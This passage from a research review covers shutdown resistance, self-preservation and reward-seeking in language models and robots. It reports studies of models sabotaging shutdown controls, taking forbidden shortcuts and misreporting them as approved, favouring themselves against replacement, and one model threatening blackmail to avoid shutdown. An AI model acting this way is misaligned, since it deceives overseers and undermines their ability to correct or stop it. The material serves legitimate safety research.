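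This explanation does not fully rule out instrumental behaviour. A model that puts its task first and removes whatever would interrupt it is treating the shutdown as an obstacle, even if it has misjudged which instruction matters more. These models mostly stopped interfering with the shutdown once the instructions made clear what people wanted. Grok 4's 67 per cent is harder to attribute to ambiguity, because the clarified instruction covered the conflict that was supposed to be confusing.

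Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, but thinks these experiments are weak evidence about whether people could switch off an AI that was about to cause an existential catastrophe, which is the question in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The models were not about to cause any significant harm. The evidence came from one study of one task, and once the models were instructed to comply, one of the thirteen accounted for most of the remaining resistance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's results weaken the evidence further.

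These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from behaviour on a list of maths problems. They are less reassuring when an owner needs to stop an ordinary robot quickly and may not have time to explain which instruction takes priority.

### What a shutdown request tells an agent

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will try to stop anyone pressing its off switch. Thorstad replies that a request to stop can change what an agent prefers. A dog that has picked up something disgusting would rather eat it than not, but prefers to drop it when told to. In the same way, an agent that cares what people want has a reason to stop when they ask. As in the off-switch game, the request is also a sign that carrying on may do harm.

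This reply works for agents that have learned to care about people's wishes, as language models seem to have done to some degree, but not for a robot whose only reward is curiosity. Such a robot might learn from the request that it is about to lose its chance to explore, but nothing in its reward would make it prefer to obey.

In another proof, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that training places no limits on how an agent values situations it has never met. The agent could then have learned any of many reward functions, and in some settings nearly all of them would favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad objects that current models apply what they learn in one situation to others, so a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never come across one.

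Preventing shutdown resistance can also make an agent less useful. In 2026, Cullen and colleagues trained simulated agents in small grid worlds to be equally likely to end up in a short or a long game, and to do well in either. The agents could lengthen a game by pressing a button, but after training they did so only about half the time, even when a longer game would have let them collect more coins.

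Recharging lets a battery-powered robot run for longer. Suppose a robot can do 2 jobs on one charge, or 8 if it stops to recharge. A robot that maximises the number of jobs it does will recharge every time. One trained to be neutral about how long it runs will recharge half the time and do 5 jobs on average. The designer could add a separate reward for recharging, but that would reintroduce the preference for running longer that the training was supposed to remove.

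### Shortcuts in ordinary office work

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, designed their experiments with the problem of unclear instructions in mind. They gave language models seven routine jobs on a simulated computer system, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one job, the model had to keep a cloud service from slowing down as its budget ran out. It could scale the service back and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without approval. In another, the model had to finish an analysis before its virtual machine shut down, and the shortcut was to interfere with the shutdown controls.

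Ten models tried every job three times under each of eight conditions, making 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 of these, or 5.1 per cent. The conditions made a large difference:

| Condition | Runs with a shortcut, out of 210 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| As above, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| As above, but with critical stakes and no monitoring | 4 | 1.9% |
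| As above, with existential stakes added | 3 | 1.4% |
| Rules about the shortcut vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The overall rate combines quite different cases. In 18 of the 86, the model had permission to take the shortcut. Where the rules clearly forbade it and the official route was open, models took the shortcut in only 17 of 840 runs, or 2 per cent.

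Models took shortcuts most often when the rules were clear and they had no permitted way to finish. Vague rules also led to more shortcuts, as the ambiguity explanation predicts, but telling models that success was critical did not. The important factor was whether the shortcut would help. The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts is particularly good evidence of this because the model had permission in both conditions.

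This is good evidence for one part of the four-part test for unintended instrumental behaviour, that the behaviour changes sensibly with circumstances. Another part, that the shortcut itself earned no reward, is harder to show. Researchers can read a curious robot's reward function, but a language model may have earned reward during training for finishing tasks by similar shortcuts. It could then be repeating a rewarded habit, although a habit would have to be quite selective to disappear when the shortcut was useless.

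The models also differed greatly in how often they took shortcuts. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in about 17 per cent of their runs and accounted for two thirds of all cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. In one blocked version of the budget job, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

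The researchers reviewed the runs and found support for a deliberate-looking shortcut in 83 of the 86 cases. In 74 of those, the model had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a document setting out the relevant rules. Some models then misreported what they had done, including one that described an unapproved transfer as approved by finance. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not treat such statements as proof of deliberate deception, and they found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests.

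They also tried simple remedies on the two Gemini models, using the three jobs with the most shortcuts and keeping the official route blocked. Without a remedy, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, and so did an approved way to report being stuck. The samples are small, but the second remedy could be useful for robots. A robot that can't reach its charger may be less likely to force its way past an obstacle if asking for help is an acceptable way to end the task.

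### Advice about being replaced

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, which asked models for recommendations. They generated 1,000 scenarios in which an organisation might replace one AI system with a slightly better one. Each model saw every scenario twice, once as the system already in use and once as its proposed replacement, with the same test scores both times.

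Suppose the current system averages 70 per cent and the new one 71. A model could reasonably recommend keeping the old system, because switching takes work, or replacing it, because the new one is better. But it should give the same advice in both roles. The researchers' self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which it did not, and favoured itself each time:

$$\text{SPR} = \frac{N(\text{keep when in use, replace when the newcomer})}{N(\text{all scenarios})}$$

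The rate ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4 Fast that does not reason before answering. Thirteen of the 23 models scored above 40 per cent. A model that answered by tossing a coin would score 25 per cent, so the lower figures need careful interpretation. However, such a model would also argue against itself in both roles just as often, and Migliarini and colleagues found that the models almost never did this.

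Models favoured themselves most when the new system was less than 2 percentage points better. They often made up drawbacks of switching when they were the system in use, then dismissed the same drawbacks when they were the new system. In a comparison with a neutral version that had no role, most of the inconsistency came from the system in use resisting replacement rather than from the new system overstating its merits.

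Several changes to the set-up affected the rate:

- **Reasoning before answering.** The rate for Qwen3-30B was 76.6 per cent in its ordinary version and 33.2 per cent in its reasoning version.
- **Relationship to the replacement.** Describing the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one lowered those two rates by 8.7 and 16.5 points. Mentioning a competitor raised each by about 5 points.
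- **An instruction to accept replacement.** This left the ordinary version at 32.1 per cent and the reasoning version at 3.2 per cent.
- **A statement that the question was an evaluation.** The ordinary version barely changed, but the reasoning version's rate fell by 13.5 points.

The last of these makes the effect of reasoning harder to interpret. A model that reasons may compare the scores more carefully, or it may recognise a test of self-preservation and give the answer that looks best.

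A low score does not necessarily show good judgement either. In a further test with real models' published results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to give way to almost any challenger, including some with lower published scores. It may have been consistent because it deferred to almost all of them.

The study does not separate self-preservation from advocacy. People assigned one side of a debate also find reasons that suit it, without believing their survival is at stake. The neutral version gave the models no side to argue for, so it can't show whether they would be just as biased on behalf of something else. A better control would cast the model as an employee who looks after the company's current database. If the model defended that database just as strongly, and promoted a new one when cast as an employee of the new database's supplier, the bias would have little to do with the model's own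 existence.

### Alarming text and purposeful action

A recommendation to keep the current system changes nothing unless someone acts on it. This may partly explain why the rates are so much higher than in *Instrumental Choices*, where taking a shortcut meant moving credits or altering controls. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so comparing their rates can't show how often a model that argues against its replacement would also act to prevent it.

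The same distinction between words and actions matters for robots. In Butter-Bench, a 2025 test by the company Andon Labs, a vacuum robot run by a language model had trouble docking while its battery was low. The model produced a lot of melodramatic text about its predicament, which did nothing to charge the battery. The Khepera robot's drive back to its charger is much stronger evidence of energy-seeking than any amount of writing about a flat battery, even though its controller could not produce language.

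Other alarming results involve no robot. In 2025, Barkur and colleagues told a language model that it had a robot body and studied how it responded. A model trained on human writing has been exposed to many stories about robots that want to live, so it can continue such a story without having any lasting aim. To test whether the model has such an aim, an experimenter would have to give it a real choice between protecting itself and finishing its task, then vary how useful self-protection was.

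Text can also be an action. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a test in which Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Unlike a complaint in a log file, a threat sent to someone who can stop the shutdown has a purpose, although the model might have been playing a role in an invented scandal.

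### Learning what the grader rewards

The evidence from language models is stronger on reward-seeking than on survival. During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores the model's answers. A model can earn high scores by doing what its developers want, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

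Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated them by changing what models had learned about the grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles, papers and textbook passages. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded one way of writing code and a developer that preferred another. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary tasks and measured

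$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the model's output has feature $f$. In the first term, the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the developer $D$ prefers its opposite; in the second, these preferences are swapped. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the developer's. With only one copy, the researchers could not have distinguished this from a model using $f$ more often because it had just been given a lot of text about $f$.

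*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The full paper gives figures for a test in which the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish its task without it.

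| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, so someone who tested it only under that condition would have thought it very reliable.

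The researchers checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. The average gap was 86 points for a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests, compared with 33 for the original. But the rise during o3's training may not occur in other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect.

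The difference may be due to how varied the training was. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. A trick that works in one environment is useless in most others, while working out what the grader rewards helps in all of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which parts of training make a trait more common. The researchers tested it on several training set-ups. Applying it to o3 and Olmo 3 might show why one changed and the other did not.

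The models did not alter the grader, so none of this behaviour is reward tampering. It also differs from that of the curious agents that got stuck in front of a noisy television. Those agents had learned which actions brought reward, but nothing suggests that they represented the reward process itself. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking only if it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it expects the grader to reward. An agent that can do this has part of what it would need to tamper deliberately.

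*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* placed language models in four deliberately flawed environments, one of which involved reward tampering, and found that the models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, but describes the pattern as "still somewhat incoherent". A model may cheat on one coding test and work honestly on the next, which is hard to explain if it has a single, stable aim of getting reward.

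## Whether a body strengthens or weakens the concern

Some language models resist being switched off, so that kind of behaviour does not require a body. A body could still make the behaviour more or less likely, and could change how much harm it does.

The wider concern is about goal-directed machines. A system is goal-directed to the extent that it adapts its actions to keep pursuing the same outcome when circumstances change. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) similarly defines an agent as, roughly, a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose someone rewires a robot so that the command to turn left makes it turn right. If the robot learns to compensate and still reaches its charger, it is goal-directed in this respect. The Khepera robot was goal-directed only within narrow limits, because it responded to its battery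 level but went to the lamps even when the charger was somewhere else.

Robots are often clumsy, but clumsiness is a different thing from a lack of direction. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two by comparing what an agent achieves with what it could achieve:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

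Here $\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]$ is the agent's expected result, $\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]$ is the expected result of acting at random, and $\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}]$ is the expected result of making full use of the agent's abilities. Suppose a robot with a slippery gripper puts away 6 cups an hour, when it would put away 2 by acting at random and could put away at most 10. It scores 0.5. If a worse gripper lowered the maximum to 6, putting away 6 cups an hour would score 1.

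*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know a system's ultimate goals. It matters less to a robot's owner, who can move the charger and see whether the robot still finds it.

A body could make instrumental behaviour less likely but more harmful, or the reverse. If a body halved the chance that a system would resist being switched off but tripled the harm when it did, the expected harm would rise by 50%.

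### How a body could make things worse

A robot needs energy and can break, so looking after itself would help it satisfy almost any drive. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues build a theory on this in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025). They call an agent vulnerable if its surroundings can damage its sensors, motors or policy, and mortal if it can enter a state from which it will never recover. They argue that a vulnerable and mortal agent needs a drive to maintain itself, and that over long periods it does this best by seeking empowerment.

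That argument doesn't show that a robot will want what it needs to last. A toaster can also be damaged or destroyed, yet it has no desire to survive. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out that a robot's body is mostly inert material that needs only electricity, whereas an animal's hormones, nerves and cells respond to the slightest threat to its survival. For a robot to develop self-protective behaviour, it needs a goal that harm to its body would interfere with, and some way of learning or working out that connection.

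Omohundro's argument for self-protection applies equally to a robot and a program on a server, since both can lose power. But engineers keep a data centre running whatever the model does, while a robot's own movements determine how fast its battery drains and whether it falls over. The robot therefore has far more chances than the model to learn that some actions keep it going.

Damage to a robot is also permanent unless someone repairs it. Christov-Moore and colleagues contrast taking the lid off a glass jar, which is easy to undo, with smashing the jar. They note that in most simulations a terminal state only moves the agent on to the next episode. When death is final, a far-sighted agent needs a much larger reward to risk dying, according to the earlier calculation of what an agent loses by dying.

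The same permanence might make a robot more careful in general. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect an agent that has experienced irreversible effects to avoid drastic actions, because they could limit its future options. This seems right for damage that affects the robot, but breaking the owner's favourite vase limits hardly any of the robot's options, so caution learned this way would protect the robot far more than the owner's belongings.

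Robots that learn for years could add to the concern, because they have longer to discover useful means. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) say that designers cannot fully anticipate what an open-ended learning robot will learn, which makes safeguards hard to design. Some robots already learn while they work. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes Robo-COP, a system that learns entirely from attempts at its assigned tasks. Its average success rate with a real robot was 50.0 per cent, compared with 38.3 per cent for a version whose policy stayed fixed. *ACCRUE* (2026) describes a method for training pretrained robot models on one task after another, keeping some of their earlier experience so that they don't forget.

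These robots do not explore for its own sake, though. *ACCRUE* rewards only success at a task. Van Lier and colleagues accept that robots whose only task is to learn as much as possible are far from what industry wants. Robo-COP also tests each update before adopting it, checking overall success and existing skills. These tests would catch many bad habits, but not one that helped with the task, so a robot that had learned to push furniture aside to clear its route would probably pass.

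The most obvious difference is that a robot's errors can hurt people. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) cites several reports of more industrial injuries after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. It also gives hypothetical examples, such as a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table, or a group of robots that run people over while trying to free themselves from a jam.

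*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports results from RoboRisk, a test with 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks. Six leading models controlled a robot arm and caused harm in 9 to 77 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model. An owner should expect much lower rates in ordinary housework, because the test consists of hazards, unsafe requests and hidden malicious instructions. With a set of safety checks called LEASH, which added less than 2 per cent to the running time, four of the six models caused no observed harm on the physical robot.

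Most of this evidence concerns accidents. A robot that accidentally knocks over a glass isn't doing so to achieve a goal, so these results help show how much harm a robot could do but not how likely it is to develop instrumental behaviour. They are still relevant because a robot that pushed past someone to reach its charger could injure them without intending to.

### How a body could make things safer

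Robots gain physical experience slowly. Dong and colleagues describe a humanoid controlled by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that took over an hour for a single attempt at handling an object, with about 90 per cent of that time spent waiting for the model. ZAP, a much smaller model, took 146 seconds on average for a real task. PEAR, a method for training models to control robots, uses 1,024 attempts for each update of the model. At 146 seconds an attempt, one physical robot would need about 42 hours for one update, not counting the time to put everything back in place. At that rate, one robot practising in a kitchen would be too slow to learn a habit that takes thousands of updates.

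But robots now do much of their learning outside their own physical trials. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) lists several other sources of training, including expert demonstrations, artificially generated experience, and world models, which predict what an action would do. Simulators can run many copies of a robot at once. According to Dong and colleagues, AI agents now do much of the slow work of building the simulated rooms. One system, DexAgent, reconstructs a real scene from a single video, and policies trained in its reconstructions have worked on real two-handed tasks.

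Data on human behaviour also helps. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that humanoids made by the company Figure completed 56 per cent of trials in tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. A model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9 per cent.

Plentiful simulated experience removes one obstacle to instrumental behaviour, but only if the simulator includes whatever the behaviour depends on. Dong and colleagues find that simulated copies of real rooms match how the rooms look more often than how they behave. If a simulated robot has no battery, it will not learn by trial and error that batteries matter, however long it practises. A pretrained language model doesn't have to learn this by trial and error, because its training text includes information about batteries.

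A body may also keep a robot from accessing its own code, as it did with the AIBO and the Nao. This is less true of robots run by software agents. *From bits to atoms* (2026) divides such machines into four layers, from physical interaction to cloud services and data, and traces how faults and attacks spread between layers. AI also writes the rewards for some robots. In ENPIRE, one of the systems that Dong and colleagues review, coding agents write the reward and the reset routines before training starts, and both then stay fixed.

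Fixing the reward before training is an important precaution, because an agent that could keep revising it during training would have the access that reward tampering requires. Dong and colleagues warn that a system can game objectives it writes for itself, and that self-improving systems keep rewriting the software around the model, which is also the part that developers control. General-purpose agents still operate the robot in only a small share of robotics papers, but that share rose from about 1 per cent in early 2026 to 4.5 per cent in October.

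A body is also reassuring because it is in one place. A robot vacuum cleaner can't copy its wheels and motor to another house, and its owner can pick it up or unplug it. However, the model that controls a robot may run in a data centre and also control a thousand other robots. Unplugging one robot then protects people near it, but it leaves the model running and does very little to address concerns about what the model has learned.

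Bodies also make robots easier to predict. Van Lier and colleagues compare robots with animals, which people have long lived alongside without being able to align them with human values. A dog can surprise its owner, but only in ways that its body, past and surroundings allow. A robot's appearance can still mislead people about how it will move. Boston Dynamics' Atlas looks like a person, but its joints allow movements that no person could make, including ways of standing up that someone nearby wouldn't expect.

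Many robots have staff who charge them, rescue them and put things back where they were. This removes most of the pressure on the robots to learn to do these things themselves. According to Dong and colleagues, even systems designed to practise without resets need people to pick up objects that the robot has dropped or knocked over.

Shipment figures suggest that most humanoids still have staff nearby. *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026) reports estimates by the research company Counterpoint that manufacturers shipped over 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. More than 60 per cent were for entertainment, education and data collection, 13 per cent for manufacturing and 5 per cent for logistics. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that shipments for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September, and attributes most of the recent growth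 to robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops. A robot performing in a shopping centre probably has someone in charge of it.

Long unattended deployment would remove the staff but wouldn't necessarily restore the pressure to learn. A manufacturer that sells a robot to run alone for months will presumably give it a reliable docking routine, and a robot that always docks successfully doesn't need to learn another way to recharge. The pressure returns when the routine fails, for instance because a pram is blocking the charger. Language models also took the most shortcuts in that kind of situation.

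A robot seldom experiences shutdown as part of its training. Engineers usually switch it off between trials, when it isn't learning, so it has no chance to connect the off switch with lost reward. This is a good reason not to expect shutdown avoidance from a robot that learns only from its own experience, but a poor one if the robot can plan, because it can then predict the effect of a switch that nobody has ever pressed. The lack of experience also means the robot has had no practice in letting people switch it off.

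### Might vulnerability make a robot care?

Christov-Moore and colleagues make the more ambitious claim that vulnerable agents may come to care about others. If a robot's future options depend on the people and machines around it, keeping them safe helps keep those options open. For example, a robot that relies on its owner to replace a worn battery has a reason to help the owner stay well. The researchers acknowledge that a robot with a drive to persist might resist shutdown, but suspect that a powerful agent with no stake in the world would be more dangerous.

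Some of the evidence they cite counts against the hopeful part of this argument. In one set of simulations, two agents each had to keep their own internal state within limits to survive, but this need alone did not lead them to care for each other. Agents that could only observe their partner's condition did not help. They helped only when the researchers made the partner's condition part of the agent's own drive.

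A robot's reason to help people can also disappear if it depends on their usefulness to the robot. A robot that needs its owner to replace its battery has less reason to look after them once it can order and fit a new one itself.

### Planning, access and the body

On a third view, the concern depends on how well a system can plan and what it has access to, and the body makes little difference. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, argue that choosing movements in physical space is no different in principle from choosing words. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats a body as one channel of influence among several, alongside software, organisations and human operators. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) includes the reply that an agent without a body would be far more powerful if it could use the internet very well.

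Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, apply a similar argument to motivation. They regard survival as one difficult, long-lasting goal among many, and see no reason why a digital environment couldn't provide others. In their example, a language model that has to make money online sells code fixes and small programs, and asks a human partner to transfer funds and get past bot checks. The example shows how much a system could do without a body, but not that it would gather resources unprompted, because its partner set the goal of making money. Ma and Narayanan also assume that energy and computing are practically free, which removes the pressure that a battery creates.

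The best test of the third view would give one model the same goal and permissions with and without a body. Nobody seems to have done this properly. Palisade Research's robot dog resisted shutdown less often in physical trials than in simulated ones, but this compares a real body with a simulated one. The difference could also easily be due to chance. The robot resisted in three of ten physical trials, and if its true rate were the 52 per cent seen in simulation, ten trials would produce three or fewer cases about 14 per cent of the time.

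Results on ordinary tasks suggest that, for now, a body makes it harder for a capable model to carry out its plans, so a model that planned to guard its charger might well fail. In one evaluation that Dong and colleagues report, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 31 per cent of open-ended robot tasks, while DM0.5, the best public policy trained for robots, succeeded at about 2 per cent. On tasks that needed precision, however, Astra succeeded at only 4 per cent and DM0.5 at nearly 17. In another study, robots moved only 64 to 72 per cent of the distance their models commanded. Simulators can hide how slow a model is by pausing while it computes. On one benchmark, between 8 and 76 seconds of robot movement took an average of 55 minutes to compute.

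This weakness may not last. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) uses the term "embodiment gain" for the abilities a model gains from sensors and motors. It notes that a model's familiar faults, such as made-up facts and responses to malicious prompts, may then become physical dangers. Developers who test only the model could miss both the new abilities and the dangers.

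Comparing three kinds of system helps to separate the effects of planning, access and a body.

| | Simple robot with an energy need | Capable model without a body | Capable model in a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| How self-protection could arise | Selection or many repeated trials | Planning, or habits from training | Planning, habits from training, or its own experience |
| What keeps it running | A battery that it may have to recharge | Servers that staff maintain | A battery, and often servers as well |
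| What it can affect | Objects within reach | Whatever its accounts and tools allow | Both |
| How people can stop it | Pick it up or cut the power | Withdraw its access and stop every copy | Cut the power, and stop the model separately if it runs elsewhere |
| Likely harm if it goes wrong | Damage or injury nearby | Lost data or money, possibly in many places at once | Any of these |

The simple Khepera robot is a counterexample to the third view. It could not plan and had no access to anything beyond its small arena, yet selection gave it the habit of seeking energy. Even when a system can't work out the value of staying in operation, evolution or learning can shape its behaviour around a need for upkeep.

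The third view works better for capable models. A model that can reason about shutdown doesn't need the practice a body would provide, and its accounts and tools may let it do more damage than a robot arm could. However, the view becomes almost impossible to disprove if "access" includes a robot's physical access to someone's home. A robot's ability to injure someone then counts as access, so the claim that access matters more than the body no longer helps identify which systems to worry about.

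Beaulieu and Kriegman think that embodiment matters only when a system must continually maintain and adapt its own body. Engineers can add this need to a program or remove it from a robot. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest simulations in which an agent's vision gets worse as its energy falls, or its motors weaken with wear. Conversely, a robot that staff charge every night does almost none of its own upkeep. If upkeep produces self-protection, the simulated agent should develop it sooner than the robot.

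A capable model in a robot is the hardest of the three to judge. The robot needs to charge its battery, and the model might work this out without ever having run flat. Its slow, inaccurate movements limit how it can physically deal with an obstacle, but not what it can do over a network. If the pram is still in front of the charger, the robot may not be able to move it safely, but it can message the owner to ask for help, and it could also lie that the baby is crying to get the owner to come.
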